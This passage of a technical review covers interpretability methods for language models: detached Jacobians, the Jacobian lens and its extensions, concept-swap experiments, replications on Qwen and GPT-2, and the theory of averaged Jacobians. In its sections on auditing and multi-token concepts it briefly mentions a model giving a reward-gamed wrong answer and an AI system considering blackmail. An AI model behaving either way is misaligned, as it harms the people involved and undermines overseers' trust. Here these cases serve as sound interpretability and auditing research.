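They also compared their frozen maps with the relation maps (LREs) of Hernandez and colleagues. For each relation, they averaged the frozen maps and offsets from three examples on Pythia-1B, then counted how often the average gave the same top answer as the model on new subjects. The average matched the model more often than the LRE did on most relations. On a few, such as the typical age of people in an occupation, both were close to random guessing.

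The comparison favours the tensor in two ways. The tensor takes the embedding of every token in the prompt as input, while an LRE starts from the subject's last token. The LRE was also fitted to input embeddings, to match the tensor, although Hernandez and colleagues had found that LREs work better on hidden states from intermediate layers, so an LRE from a middle layer may well have done better.

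Still, it is notable that frozen maps worked on new subjects at all, since Golden warns that they change drastically between nearby inputs. The normalisation example suggests that one reason is that a frozen normalisation factor remains correct for any state of similar size. This may be why the LRE needed a correction factor of 2.5 here and the tensor needed none.

Atad and colleagues also prove a bound on the error of their map after a perturbation ε:

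error ≤ ‖T‖ ‖ε‖ + ‖F(X + ε) − F(X)‖.

The bound is a poor guide to local accuracy. It adds the largest change the map could predict to the change that actually occurs, as if the two pointed in opposite directions. Predicting that the output stays at F(X) gives an error equal to the actual change alone, which is never larger than the bound. For SiLU at x = 2 and a step of 0.1, the bound is 0.197, while the constant prediction is off by 0.109, the detached map by 0.021, and the tangent by 0.0002. The detached map's error is far below its bound here, but the proof doesn't show why.

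### Many matrices give the same output

It is easy to find a matrix that is exact at one input. For any function and any non-zero input x with output y, the matrix y xᵀ / ‖x‖² multiplied by x gives y. This is true whether y came from a transformer, a lookup table or a random number generator. An error of 10⁻¹³ confirms that Golden froze the right terms and that his code is correct, but by itself it is not evidence about how the model works.

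The detached Jacobian is more worth studying than this trivial matrix because it comes from the model's own weights and activations. But even the model's own formulas can be split into a frozen part and a live part in more than one way. Suppose a SwiGLU unit has the input (2, 3), where 2 goes into SiLU and 3 goes into the other branch. The output is SiLU(2) × 3 ≈ 1.762 × 3 ≈ 5.285.

| Choice | Weight on first input | Weight on second input | Weights times inputs |
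|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze the SiLU branch | 0 | 1.762 | 5.285 |
| Freeze the other branch and the sigmoid | 2.642 | 0 | 5.285 |
| True derivative | 3.272 | 1.762 | 11.829 |

Both frozen versions reproduce the output exactly, and so does any weighted average of the two. One attributes the whole output to the second input, and the other attributes it to the first. The true derivative shows that both inputs matter, but it needs an offset to reproduce the output.

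*Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* freezes the SiLU branch for Llama 3. A different choice would change each MLP's matrix and could change the singular vectors that Golden interprets as the input features driving a prediction. Repeating the analysis on a trained model with several exact splits would show how much these vectors change and which findings depend on the choice. Atad and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem. They say they chose some of their linearisations, including the one for activation functions, for simplicity and not because they give the best approximation.

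### What the frozen factors leave out

Even if everyone agreed on one split, the matrix A(x) would omit the computation that produced it. For example, a bias-free ReLU network can compute the absolute value function as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The exact linear map is multiplication by 1 at x = 3 and multiplication by −1 at x = −3. The function is nonlinear because the sign of x determines which map applies, and neither map contains that rule.

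Attention weights pose the same problem on a larger scale. For "Miles Davis plays the", the detached Jacobian includes the effect of a head attending from the last token to the musician's name. It leaves out the comparison of hidden states that made the head attend there, so it can't predict where the head would attend in another prompt.

Golden responds to the objection that the map is valid only at one point. Language models receive tokens, whose embeddings are isolated points, so he sees no obvious need to study the space between them. This is reasonable if the aim is to explain one prediction from its input embeddings. But many questions about a model involve a change, such as replacing "Miles Davis" with "Cat Stevens", and the frozen factors change when the input moves from one valid point to another. The response also doesn't cover interventions on hidden states, which can take values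 between those that ordinary prompts produce.

Golden makes a stronger claim in a comment on *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic commissioned for its work on the Jacobian lens. The review distinguishes methods that find the variables a model stores from methods that find the algorithm computing them, and it puts the Jacobian lens firmly in the first group. Golden replies that a detached Jacobian can capture exactly how a model computes a representation for a particular input, and that it gives the representation's exact dimensionality because there are no higher-order terms. Those terms are absent only because freezing removed them, and a higher-order expansion of the original model would still have to include them.

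Golden's claim holds if "how" means which vectors the model added and which token each came from, given the gates and attention weights it used. This account is useful, and it is exact once we fix the split, but it doesn't explain why the model used those gates and weights. Golden proposes computing detached Jacobians for many predictions and looking for patterns among them, which he calls a difficult but tractable problem. These Jacobians could show how A(x) varies with the prompt, but to explain the variation we would have to study the computations that the method freezes.

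## What can be read from a Jacobian averaged over many contexts?

A detached Jacobian is exact for one prompt, with no guarantee for any other. The Jacobian lens (J-lens) of Gurnee and colleagues applies the same matrix to every prompt, so it is only approximate, but it can turn any hidden state in a layer into a ranked list of words. In an average context, the state would make the model more likely to write the top-ranked words, now or later.

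### From a thousand texts to a list of words

For layer ℓ, the lens uses the matrix

J_ℓ = E[ ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_ℓ(t) ],

where h_ℓ(t) is the hidden state at layer ℓ and position t, and h_final(t′) is the last-layer state at position t′. The average E runs over prompts, source positions t, and target positions t′ from t onwards. The fit uses the shortcut described earlier, in which one backward pass sums the effects on all target positions. A pass for entry i of the target state gives that entry's gradient at every layer and source position. Averaging these gradients over source positions gives row i of each layer's matrix for that sequence. The researchers then average the matrices over 1,000 sequences of text similar to the model's pretraining data.

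The shortcut sums over target positions instead of averaging over them as the formula does. A sequence of 128 tokens has 8,256 pairs of source and target positions, and the procedure divides their sum by 128 instead of 8,256. This makes the fitted matrix 64.5 times as large as a plain average over pairs, but doesn't affect the readout, because the final normalisation removes overall scale. Summing also makes the matrix easier to interpret, as a state's average effect on its own position plus its total effect on all later ones.

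To read a hidden state h, the lens multiplies it by J_ℓ and applies the model's own final steps:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h)),

where norm is the final normalisation and W_U is the unembedding matrix. Replacing J_ℓ with the identity matrix gives the logit lens. Each row of W_U J_ℓ belongs to one token and is called its J-lens vector. Apart from the normalisation's learned scale, a token ranks higher when its vector has a larger dot product with the hidden state.

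*J-Space* (2026), an article that explains the method, gives a small example on Gemma-3-4B, an open 34-layer model. The prompt is "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". In the logit lens, "spider" and "legs" appear only after layer 26. In the J-lens, "spiders" appears at layer 21 and ranks first in layers 22 to 24, then words such as "legs" and "claws" rank above it. "Spiders" would be a strange next word here, but finding a sensible one requires the concept.

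### Which parts of the recipe matter?

Gurnee and colleagues varied most of the steps on Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5.

| Choice | Default | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Second-to-last layer | Last layer |
| Attention weights | Free to change | Frozen |
| Target positions | The source and all later positions | Only the source, or only later positions |
| Averaging | Mean | Median, or a mean without outliers |
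| Number of sequences | 1,000 | 1 to 1,000 |

The default target on Sonnet 4.5 is one layer earlier than in the formula. The researchers found that including the last block sometimes adds noise to the readout, perhaps because this block is specialised for calibrating the next-token prediction. They tried using the median instead of the mean because a few prompts and positions have unusually large Jacobians that could dominate a mean. They also tried leaving out the first tokens of each sequence.

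Most of these choices made little difference. The mean with the second-to-last layer was slightly better at finding intermediate concepts. Freezing attention sometimes gave vectors with a larger effect on the model's output, which is surprising because it removes the pattern route. That route may vary more between contexts and mostly add noise to an average.

The choice of target positions may matter more than the other choices. The external reviewer commissioned by Anthropic interprets the results as showing that a lens restricted to the source's own position is only mildly better than the logit lens, so most of the full lens's advantage over the logit lens comes from later tokens. The reviewer explains this with the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". At "Jordan", the model already retrieves facts such as "basketball", which is unlikely to be the next word but likely to appear soon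 after. A lens that counts only the current position's output would tend to miss it.

### Three lenses on six tasks

Six sets of prompts test the J-lens against the logit lens and the tuned lens. They cover two-step facts, word associations, translation, the order of operations in arithmetic, rhymes planned ahead in poetry, and typos. Each prompt has an intermediate concept that is known in advance. The concept is always a single token that is neither in the prompt nor the model's predicted output.

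A lens recovers the concept at k if, at one position chosen beforehand, the concept is among the lens's top k tokens in any layer. The overall score combines the recovery rates for many values of k, and a lens that always ranks the concept first scores 1. The J-lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two-step facts and associations and substantial on the other four. The tuned lens came last, and it recovered almost nothing on associations and poetry. In those two sets, the lens reads at a full stop or a line break, so the next token carries little information about the concept.

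Answering one prompt takes two steps, first "Mars" and then "red". The J-lens shows "color" in the lower-middle layers, then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens shows "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but only fragments such as "vah" below layer 58 (layers are numbered as percentages of the model's depth). The tuned lens shows "red" from layer 38 onwards, and "Mars" ranks lower if it appears at all.

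The scoring probably favours the J-lens somewhat, because a hit in any layer counts and a lens whose readout changes with depth has more chances than one that repeats the final answer in every layer. The causal tests don't have this problem. The researchers removed each lens's vector for the intermediate concept from the hidden states and measured how far the model's output distribution moved. On two-step facts, removing the J-lens vector had roughly twice the effect of removing either of the others. Swapping one concept's vector for another's also changed the answer more often with the J-lens, in all three sizes of Claude model tested.

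The J-lens predicts the next token poorly, but the researchers don't count this as a defect, because describing a hidden state and predicting the output are conflicting aims in the layers they care about. Suppose a layer's hidden state represents "Mars" but not yet the colour. A good description of that state should rank "Mars" first, even if a good predictor of the output could infer "red" from other clues and rank that first.

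This argument is convincing, especially since the causal tests support it. But it means that a good J-lens and a badly fitted one can both agree poorly with the next token, so checking a new lens requires prompts with known intermediate concepts.

### Exchanging one concept for another

The researchers use J-lens vectors to edit hidden states as well as to read them. To swap a concept with vector v_s for one with vector v_t, they place the two vectors side by side in a matrix V and compute the coordinates c = V†h, where V† is the pseudoinverse. They then exchange the two numbers in c and write the result back:

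h_new = h + V(c_swapped − c).

Let v_s = (1, 0, 0) for "spider", v_t = (0.6, 0.8, 0) for "ant", and the state h = (3.6, 0.8, 5). The coordinates of h along v_s and v_t are 3 and 1, since 3v_s + v_t = (3.6, 0.8, 0). Exchanging them gives v_s + 3v_t = (2.8, 2.4, 0), so the new state is (2.8, 2.4, 5). The dot product with "spider" falls from 3.6 to 2.8, and the one with "ant" rises from 2.8 to 3.6. The third component, which is outside the plane of the two vectors, stays at 5.

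Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. When "spider" is replaced with "ant" at every token position, it answers 6. Across 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

If the "spider" vector overlapped with the vector for "8", the swap would change the answer directly, and these results would be weaker evidence. To test this, the researchers also swapped the answers' vectors and compared the layers at which each swap worked. Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network, which suggests that the model uses that concept before it has computed the answer. The external reviewer found this persuasive, but in the reviewer's own runs on Qwen 3.6 27B, the two kinds of swap were about equally effective on some prompts, so the separation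 may not be as clear in every model.

An arithmetic example gives independent support for the lens readings. For "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the J-lens on Opus 4.5 shows 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers. In activation patching with average differences between hidden states, which doesn't involve the lens, changing the 21 altered the answer only around layer 71, and changing the 42 altered it around layer 79. These layers are close to where each number ranks first in the lens output.

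The model can also use the same vector to answer several questions. For example, swapping "France" for "China" changes its answers about the capital, language and continent. Across 16 such questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap gave the intended answer in 76 of 192 trials at normal strength and 101 at double strength. At normal strength, it worked in 42 of 48 trials for countries but in none of the 48 for numbers. Failures were concentrated in trials where the hidden state contained little of the original concept's vector before the swap. The model may represent small numbers along directions that the lens doesn't capture, or it may compute with them in some other way.

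### A small part of the hidden state with a large effect

There are more tokens than dimensions, so combinations of the J-lens vectors can reproduce almost any hidden state. Gurnee and colleagues allow only a few vectors in each combination, usually at most 25, with no negative weights, so that a state can be described as partly "inside" the lens. They call the set of all states built this way the J-space. Any other state can be split into its closest point in the J-space and a remainder.

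They then tested which part of a concept's representation matters. In one prompt, they asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. For each item, they computed a concept vector without the lens by taking the hidden state just before the model answers "Tell me about" that item and subtracting the average for 100 other concepts. They approximated this vector with 16 J-lens vectors, which captured a median of only 6–7% of its variance. Finally, they swapped items using either this J-space component or the remainder.

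A second test used 90 two-step questions. This time, the concept vector came from prompts that imply the same intermediate concept in different ways, and the J-space component was built from 25 J-lens vectors. That component typically accounted for 10–15% of the variance.

| Direction used for the swap | New item reaches the top five | Two-step answer changes as intended |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
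| J-space component of the concept vector | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-lens coordinates held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The last row tests whether the remainder works by causing later layers to write the concept back into the J-space. Preventing them from doing so almost eliminates the remainder's effect, so it seems to work mainly in this way.

The 59% figure comes from the naming test, in which the researchers rescaled all the edits to the same size. A component with 6.5% of a vector's variance has about a quarter of its length, so equalising the sizes enlarges it about 3.8 times relative to the remainder. The test therefore shows that J-space directions have far more effect per unit of length, but not that the component has ten times the remainder's effect at their natural sizes.

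The naming result also follows partly from how J-lens vectors are defined, as the directions that make the model output particular words. The results on two-step questions are better evidence, since the model never outputs the intermediate concept.

In the middle layers, about 25 J-lens vectors are typically active at once in a whole hidden state. They explain at most 10% of the variance beyond what the same number of random directions would explain. As *J-Space* points out, this doesn't mean that the J-space takes up a tenth of the model's dimensions, and variance doesn't measure information.

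*J-Space* compares the J-space to the global workspace proposed in neuroscience. In that theory, information becomes consciously accessible when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. The researchers cite evidence that the model can report the contents of the J-space, hold them on request and use them for several purposes. They acknowledge that a transformer lacks the brain's recurrent connections, and they take no position on whether models have experiences. According to *J-Space*, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache see strong evidence of this kind of availability and only preliminary signs of self-monitoring. The results on swaps and ablations don't depend on the comparison.

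### What the lens misses

A concept can affect the model's output without going through its J-lens vector. In one experiment, researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the hidden states. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model changed its answer from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" was among the top lens tokens in both cases, so a word's presence in the readout doesn't show that the model is using it for the task.

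The model can also use information that doesn't appear in the readout. When it continues a text with lines of a fixed width, it breaks them in roughly the right place, which requires some count of the characters, but no number appears in the lens. If the prompt asks for the length of a line, numbers do appear, and swapping them changes the answer.

The readout also may not describe the text. When the researchers showed the model JavaScript code and told it to imagine the code was in Python, "Python" rose sharply in the lens. They also trained a probe to detect real Python code and removed the probe's J-space component. The instruction barely changed this probe's output, although real Python code changed it a lot. A reader who saw only the lens could therefore mistake an imagined property for one the model had detected.

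In roughly the first third of the layers, the readouts are mostly noise. The early layers may not yet contain concepts that the model could put into words, or the average Jacobian may fail across so many layers. One experiment suggests that something in the model changes at the boundary. Researchers blended the input embeddings of two countries in varying proportions. Before about layer 38, the hidden state changed gradually with the mixture, but from that layer on it switched sharply from one country to the other. This measurement doesn't use the lens, so the boundary is probably not just an artefact of the lens. However, the experiment doesn't show whether the early layers contain concepts that a better lens could read.

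The J-lens also outputs only a list of words, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" show that three concepts are present but not how the model relates them. This limited the lens in a test of automated auditing, where an AI investigator had to judge 18 claims about a model's internal states from six transcripts. On four transcripts, the investigator did about as well with the lens as with a trained system that describes hidden states in sentences. On another, where the model had given a wrong answer that a reward function would score highly, the investigator scored 4.5 out of 10 with the lens and 10 with the trained system. The lens had shown "reward", "contestant" and "rejection", which were too vague to establish what the model had represented. The test favors the trained system, though, because the researchers had used it to find the correct answers.

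Even in the middle layers, some readouts make no sense to a human reader. Gurnee and colleagues don't know how many of these are noise and how many are real concepts that lack a one-token name.

### Concepts longer than one token

Each J-lens vector corresponds to one token, so the lens shows "blackmail" only as "black" and "photosynthesis" only as "phot". Averaging the scores of a word's tokens doesn't help. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) points out that an average of vectors is the same for "black hole" and "hole black".

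Gurnee and colleagues propose two extensions. Their template lens starts from a list of about 12,700 common words. For each word w, Claude writes short passages that stop just before w would naturally appear. The researchers average the hidden states at the ends of these passages to get a mean μ_w, and compute

t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ_w − μ),

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance over all the passages and λ is a small ridge penalty. Stein's lemma suggests that t_w should resemble a J-lens vector. It is the direction that best separates passages leading up to w from the others, and it works for words of any length.

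On 126 two-step prompts, the J-lens recovered longer concepts less often, while the template lens did about equally well at every length. Swapping the template for Tchaikovsky with Beethoven's also changed the model's answer about the nationality of the composer of Swan Lake from Russian to German, which swapping the first tokens of their names did not do. But templates come from correlations rather than derivatives, and like the tuned lens, they sometimes show the final answer instead of the intermediate step. Building a template also takes a few hundred forward passes per word.

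The oracle lens replaces the fixed list with two fine-tuned models. One generates phrases for a hidden state, and the other converts each phrase into a template-like vector. Reinforcement learning then trains the first model to generate phrases whose vectors together reconstruct the state. On Haiku 4.5, the phrases explained 31% of the variance after whitening (rescaling so that all directions vary equally). In a transcript where an AI system considers blackmail, the J-lens shows "black", while the oracle lens produces "blackmail him by revealing". The phrase is much more informative, but fine-tuning two models gives up the simplicity that makes the J-lens attractive.

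Gong and colleagues avoid both the word list and the fine-tuning. Their Concept Lens treats high-ranking J-lens tokens as possible beginnings of concepts and has the model complete each one, given the original prompt. Each completed candidate is inserted into a fixed text, which consists of an instruction to remember the concept followed by "The capital of France is Paris." Subtracting the usual hidden states over that unrelated sentence from the observed ones gives a vector for the candidate. The method then uses the J-lens matrices to map this vector to the layer under study, and ranks the candidate alongside ordinary tokens by how well it matches the original hidden state.

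The vectors were tested on 500 single-token words, each split in two, such as "airport" into "air" and "port". In all five open models, which had 8 to 70 billion parameters, the vector for the pair was closest to the whole word's J-lens vector in at least 98% of cases.

They then tried the full method on 2,400 two-step prompts per model, in which the intermediate concepts were several tokens long. The concept reached the top ten in at least one middle layer in 36.6% of cases on average, compared with 21.7% for the template lens. Using R-lens, another lens for single tokens, in place of the J-lens raised the figure to 54.5%. When the researchers added the right concept to the candidates by hand, it reached the top ten in 80% to 99% of cases, depending on the model and the lens, so the main difficulty is proposing the concept.

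The proposals also make the results harder to interpret. Given the correct first token and the original prompt, the models completed the concept correctly 89.9% of the time, so they may be solving the puzzle again rather than reading the answer from the hidden state. The ranking step partly guards against this, because it scores each candidate against the hidden state and ignores how likely the model was to propose it.

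### Does the lens work on other models?

Gurnee and colleagues worked with Anthropic's models, whose weights aren't public. The external reviewer and two students fitted the J-lens to Qwen 3.6 27B on only 25 prompts and reproduced several of the findings. They also fitted a J-lens to Qwen3.5-397B on four prompts, which took about an hour on eight H200 GPUs. Its results seemed reasonable, though they checked them less carefully.

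Qwen's vocabulary includes many Chinese tokens that stand for whole phrases, so its lens can show concepts that an English vocabulary would split across several tokens. On ambiguous sentences, such as a line of verse without context, the Qwen lens showed tokens meaning "what does it mean" and "this sentence", sometimes followed by "song" or "poem". Suppressing these tokens' vectors made the model worse at working out the context. These results are preliminary, but they illustrate how much the readout depends on the vocabulary. The reviewer considers the lens clearly useful for suggesting hypotheses about a model but less useful for confirming them.

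By contrast, an amateur replication on GPT-2 failed. It measured how highly each lens ranked the model's own next-token prediction on 60 prompts. The J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) and at 22 of 23 layers in GPT-2 Medium (355 million). In the early layers of GPT-2 Small, the J-lens typically ranked the predicted token in the thousands, while the logit lens ranked it in roughly the top 50. A coding error seems unlikely, because the derivatives matched direct measurements and the J-lens reduced exactly to the logit lens when J was the identity.

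The choice of metric explains much of this. The J-lens also predicts the next token worse than the logit lens on Sonnet 4.5, so the GPT-2 result doesn't contradict the original findings. The replication didn't test for intermediate concepts, where the J-lens is supposed to do better.

It did include a fairer test, on the tokens one to five places after the next one. The J-lens again scored worse than the logit lens, by 8 to 9 nats of log-probability in GPT-2 Small and by 5 to 7 in GPT-2 Medium. This result is more of a problem for the method, which averages over later positions to capture what the model may output later. Still, these tokens are often function words and punctuation, and a lens can score well by favouring common tokens. One altered version of the J-lens beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers while producing only nine different top tokens over the 60 prompts, all filler such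 as commas. Token frequency doesn't explain the whole gap, though. Removing the final bias term, which favours common tokens in both lenses, made both much worse, and the J-lens still scored worse than the logit lens at every layer.

Averaging may also work less well on GPT-2. Leaving out the first 32 positions of each sequence improved the J-lens's average rank in the early layers from about 8,300 to about 400, although it still did worse in the comparison. On Sonnet 4.5, leaving out the first few tokens made no meaningful difference. The Qwen replication skipped the first four tokens because the first tokens in a sequence often have unusually large hidden states. The averaging procedure can therefore need adjusting between models.

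Model size may also be part of the explanation, but the evidence is limited. The logit lens happens to work well on GPT-2, so there is less for the J-lens to correct. The spider example suggests that 4 billion parameters can be enough, though it is a single prompt. Gong and colleagues found usable J-lens readouts in models with 8 billion parameters or more. None of these studies compared the lenses on intermediate concepts in a model as small as GPT-2. That comparison would require two-step questions that the model can answer without writing out the first step, and GPT-2 can probably answer very few.

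## Why should an average of local maps mean anything?

Each Jacobian averaged into the J-lens describes the network accurately only near its own input, and the average may not resemble any of them.

Suppose a hidden state has two directions, v₁ and v₂, and the model meets two contexts equally often. In both contexts, one unit of v₁ adds 1 to the first output. One unit of v₂ adds 3 to the second output in context A but subtracts 3 in context B, perhaps because B contains an instruction to say the opposite of what is true. Writing diag(p, q) for the matrix with p and q on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, we get

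J_A = diag(1, 3), J_B = diag(1, −3), average = diag(1, 0).

The average keeps v₁ and erases v₂, although v₂ has three times the effect of v₁ in each context.

Averaging can also hide a pattern that every matrix shares. If half the Jacobians are diag(9, 1) and half are diag(1, 9), each one stretches one direction nine times as much as the other, but their average, diag(5, 5), stretches both equally. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* proves a general version of this and looks for similar distortions in four open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. For each model, the researchers computed 768 Jacobians from the middle layer to the last, using texts that ranged from Swahili encyclopedia articles to recipes. In two-dimensional plots of the singular values and singular vectors, the mean Jacobian differed from the individual ones, but the plots don't show how much this matters for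 a lens.

The average has one meaning that requires no assumptions about how hidden states are distributed. Multiplying the mean Jacobian by a small change δ gives, to first order, the average change that δ would cause across contexts. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, interpret J-lens vectors this way. The dot product of a token's vector with δ is the expected change in that token's score, summed over the current and later positions, if the final normalisation factor stays fixed. In the example, the mean Jacobian correctly gives zero as the average change in the second output when v₂ is added in a random context, even though the change is never zero in any single context.

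This justifies using the average to predict the typical effect of a small edit. But the lens multiplies the matrix by a whole hidden state, which isn't a small change. Using the lens to read a state therefore needs a further argument.

### Is it the best linear fit?

Yan and colleagues argue from Stein's lemma that the mean Jacobian is linked to regression. A regression is fitted to whole states, so if the mean Jacobian is close to the regression slope, that would explain why the lens can be used to read whole states.

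 Their derivation starts from an identity that also holds for other smooth distributions:

E[J(h)] = −E[f(h) s(h)ᵀ],

where f is the function from the hidden state to the average later state, and s(h) is the gradient of the log-density at h. For a Gaussian, s(h) is a linear function of h and the right side becomes the regression slope. For other distributions, s(h) has an additional part, which produces the gap between the mean Jacobian and the regression.

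A second error arises because even the best matrix can't reproduce a nonlinear function. Yan and colleagues add the squares of the two errors, but one is an error in the output and the other is a difference between matrices, so we have to weight the square of the second by the variance of the source. In the earlier example of x³ on the range from −1 to 1, the best slope of 0.6 has a mean squared error of 0.023. The mean derivative is 1, which is 0.4 higher, and the variance of x is 1/3, so the extra error is 0.4² × 1/3 = 0.053. The total is 0.076, which matches the error for a slope of 1. Without the weighting, the total would be 0.183.

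In Qwen3-8B, the error from nonlinearity shrinks as the source layer approaches the target, as does the gap between the two matrices. Yan and colleagues attribute the lens's poor readouts in early layers to the large errors there. This is plausible, but any approximation should improve when fewer layers remain, so the trend only weakly supports their particular explanation.

*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* objects that transformer hidden states are far from Gaussian, with heavy tails and a few entries that are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Such outliers can make the mean derivative very different from the regression slope. Suppose x is drawn from a zero-mean Gaussian whose standard deviation is 1 in 99% of cases and 10 in the other 1%. For x³, the mean derivative is about 6, but the regression slope is about 152 because the rare large values dominate the regression.

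A cubic exaggerates the problem, since normalisation limits how strongly later layers respond to large states. A linear function would have no gap under any distribution. So the objection shows that the Gaussian lemma isn't enough on its own, but it doesn't show that the gap is large in the layers where the lens works well. Yan and colleagues' correction term is the right way to find out, but their measurements cover only one model.

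*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* gives another reason to distinguish the two methods, but overstates the difference. If a hidden state represents "basketball", a regression also picks up associations that later layers will add. The reviewer argues that the lens shows only what the state already contains, because the tiny change behind a derivative leaves no room for such processing. But the Jacobian includes the slope of every later layer, so if those layers turn "basketball" into "Chicago" in most contexts, "Chicago" will appear in the average too.

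But the reviewer is probably right that the difference matters in practice, since the J-lens is much better than the tuned lens at finding intermediate concepts. But the two lenses also have different targets, so a better test of Yan and colleagues' account would be to fit an ordinary regression to the same average of later states and check whether it finds the same intermediate concepts.

### A few pairs of positions dominate

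Yan and colleagues also used the Jacobian energy of each source–target pair to examine which positions contribute most to the average. A small share of pairs holds most of the energy, and this concentration increases in later layers. Some of the strongest pairs link a position to itself or to a nearby one, a pattern Yan and colleagues associate with predicting the next token. Others link a few source positions to many later targets, or many earlier sources to a few targets, a pattern they associate with important concepts.

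If the weaker pairs mostly add noise, leaving them out should improve the lens. The researchers tested this on Qwen3-8B with lenses fitted on 200 examples, using the six prompt sets from the original J-lens study. Their score counts the layer and position combinations where an intermediate concept is among the lens's top ten tokens.

| Pairs used to build the lens | Average score |
|---|---|
| All | 18.7 |
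| Top 50% by energy | 18.6 |
| Top 20% | 22.1 |
| Top 10% | 22.0 |
| Top 1% | 16.5 |
| Source and target at the same position | 17.1 |
| Source and target at different positions | 15.0 |

A lens built from a tenth of the pairs scores better than the original, but a hundredth is too few. The gains came mainly from translation, arithmetic and typos, while two-step facts did not improve. A lens also scores higher if it shows the same concept in more places, even if it doesn't find that concept in more prompts. Yan and colleagues describe the work as unfinished and report no error bars.

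Pairs at the same position do nearly as well as the full set, but the reviewer had concluded that most of the J-lens's advantage over the logit lens comes from later positions. Both results can be true, since Yan and colleagues didn't include the logit lens in this comparison. Together, though, they leave the role of later positions unclear.

High energy also doesn't guarantee that a response survives averaging. In the two-context example, v₂ supplies 90% of the energy in each context but contributes nothing to the average, so we also need to know whether the responses agree across contexts.

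### Size and agreement

*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* separates the size of a direction's responses from their agreement. Take a direction v in the source layer and measure the response to a small change along it, in each context and at each lag (the number of tokens from source to target). The paper defines three factors:

- **Magnitude** is the average length of the response over all contexts and lags.
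- **Lag coherence** measures agreement between lags. We average the responses over lags within each context, take the average length of the results, and divide by the magnitude.
- **Context coherence** measures agreement between contexts. It is the length of the response averaged over everything, divided by the average length of the within-context averages.

Both coherences lie between 0 and 1. For example, suppose a direction affects a single output as follows:

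| | One token later | Two tokens later | Average over lags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context A | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Context B | 2 | −4 | −1 |

The magnitude is (4 + 2 + 2 + 4) / 4 = 3. The averages over lags have lengths 3 and 1, with a mean of 2, so the lag coherence is 2/3. The overall average has length 1, so the context coherence is 1/2. Multiplying the three factors gives 3 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 1, which is the length of the mean Jacobian's response to v.

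This product determines the mean Jacobian's singular values. The largest one is

σ₁ = max over unit directions v of (magnitude × lag coherence × context coherence).

Each later singular direction maximises the same product among directions perpendicular to the earlier ones. In the two-context example, the product is 1 × 1 × 1 = 1 for v₁ and 3 × 1 × 0 = 0 for v₂. A token's J-lens vector is a weighted sum of these singular directions, with more weight on those that have a large singular value and whose effect on the last layer points towards that token's unembedding vector.

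The formula doesn't assume Gaussian states, so it avoids the objection to the first account. But it is true by definition, because the denominators cancel, so it would hold even for an average of random matrices. It becomes informative only when we measure the factors for features in a real model.

The paper connects magnitude to Lyapunov exponents, which measure how quickly a small disturbance grows or shrinks as a system evolves. A disturbance that doubles at every step has an exponent of log 2, or about 0.69, and one that halves has an exponent of about −0.69. The analogy treats a transformer's layers as time and its token positions as space, so a change that grows eightfold over 14 layers has an exponent of about 0.15 per layer. On this view, the lens favours disturbances that grow through the layers and have much the same effect at every later position. The analogy links the lens to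 the mathematics of dynamical systems, but the product formula doesn't depend on it.

The analysis starts at a lag of one token, whereas the original lens also includes the source's own position. At that position, the residual stream adds the same identity matrix in every context, so the theory leaves out a term that averaging preserves exactly.

### Tests on a hidden Markov model

To test the theory, the researchers used a hidden Markov model, a process that produces visible tokens from hidden variables that change at random according to fixed rules. Three hidden variables each move around a ring of positions. At every step, each variable continues its usual motion with a probability called its persistence, and otherwise jumps to a random position. Tokens reveal the variables only 20% of the time, so a good predictor has to remember earlier tokens.

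The researchers calculated all three factors from the simple formula for the best possible predictor, a Bayes filter. They then trained two-layer transformers on the same task, with eight random seeds per test, and checked whether the lens ranked the variables in the predicted order.

| What differs between the variables | Predicted factor | Result in the transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence of 0.8, 0.9 or 0.95 | Magnitude of 0.82, 1.23 or 1.50 | Predicted order in every seed |
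| Rotation of 180°, 90° or 0° per token | Lag coherence of 0.24, 0.35 or 1 | Predicted order in every seed at one layer and all but one at the other |
| How consistently a token shows the variable's true state | Context coherence of 0, 0.75 or 1 | Predicted order, with more noise |

The theory also predicts when one variable will overtake another. For example, its formula gives a tie between a stationary variable with a persistence of 0.65 and one with a persistence of 0.95 that rotates by 90° per token. The predicted crossing points were almost exact for the Bayes filter and off by up to about 0.07 for the transformers. This is a fairly demanding test because the prediction depends on how magnitude trades off against coherence.

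The context test resembles the two-context example. Part of the previous token determines whether the current token shows a variable's true state or its opposite. When the two are equally likely, the variable should disappear from the average. But in the transformers, its context coherence was well above zero. The researchers suggest that transformers may tend to process information independently of context. If large language models do the same, averaging would hide less than the theory implies, but the paper tests the theory only on toy models.

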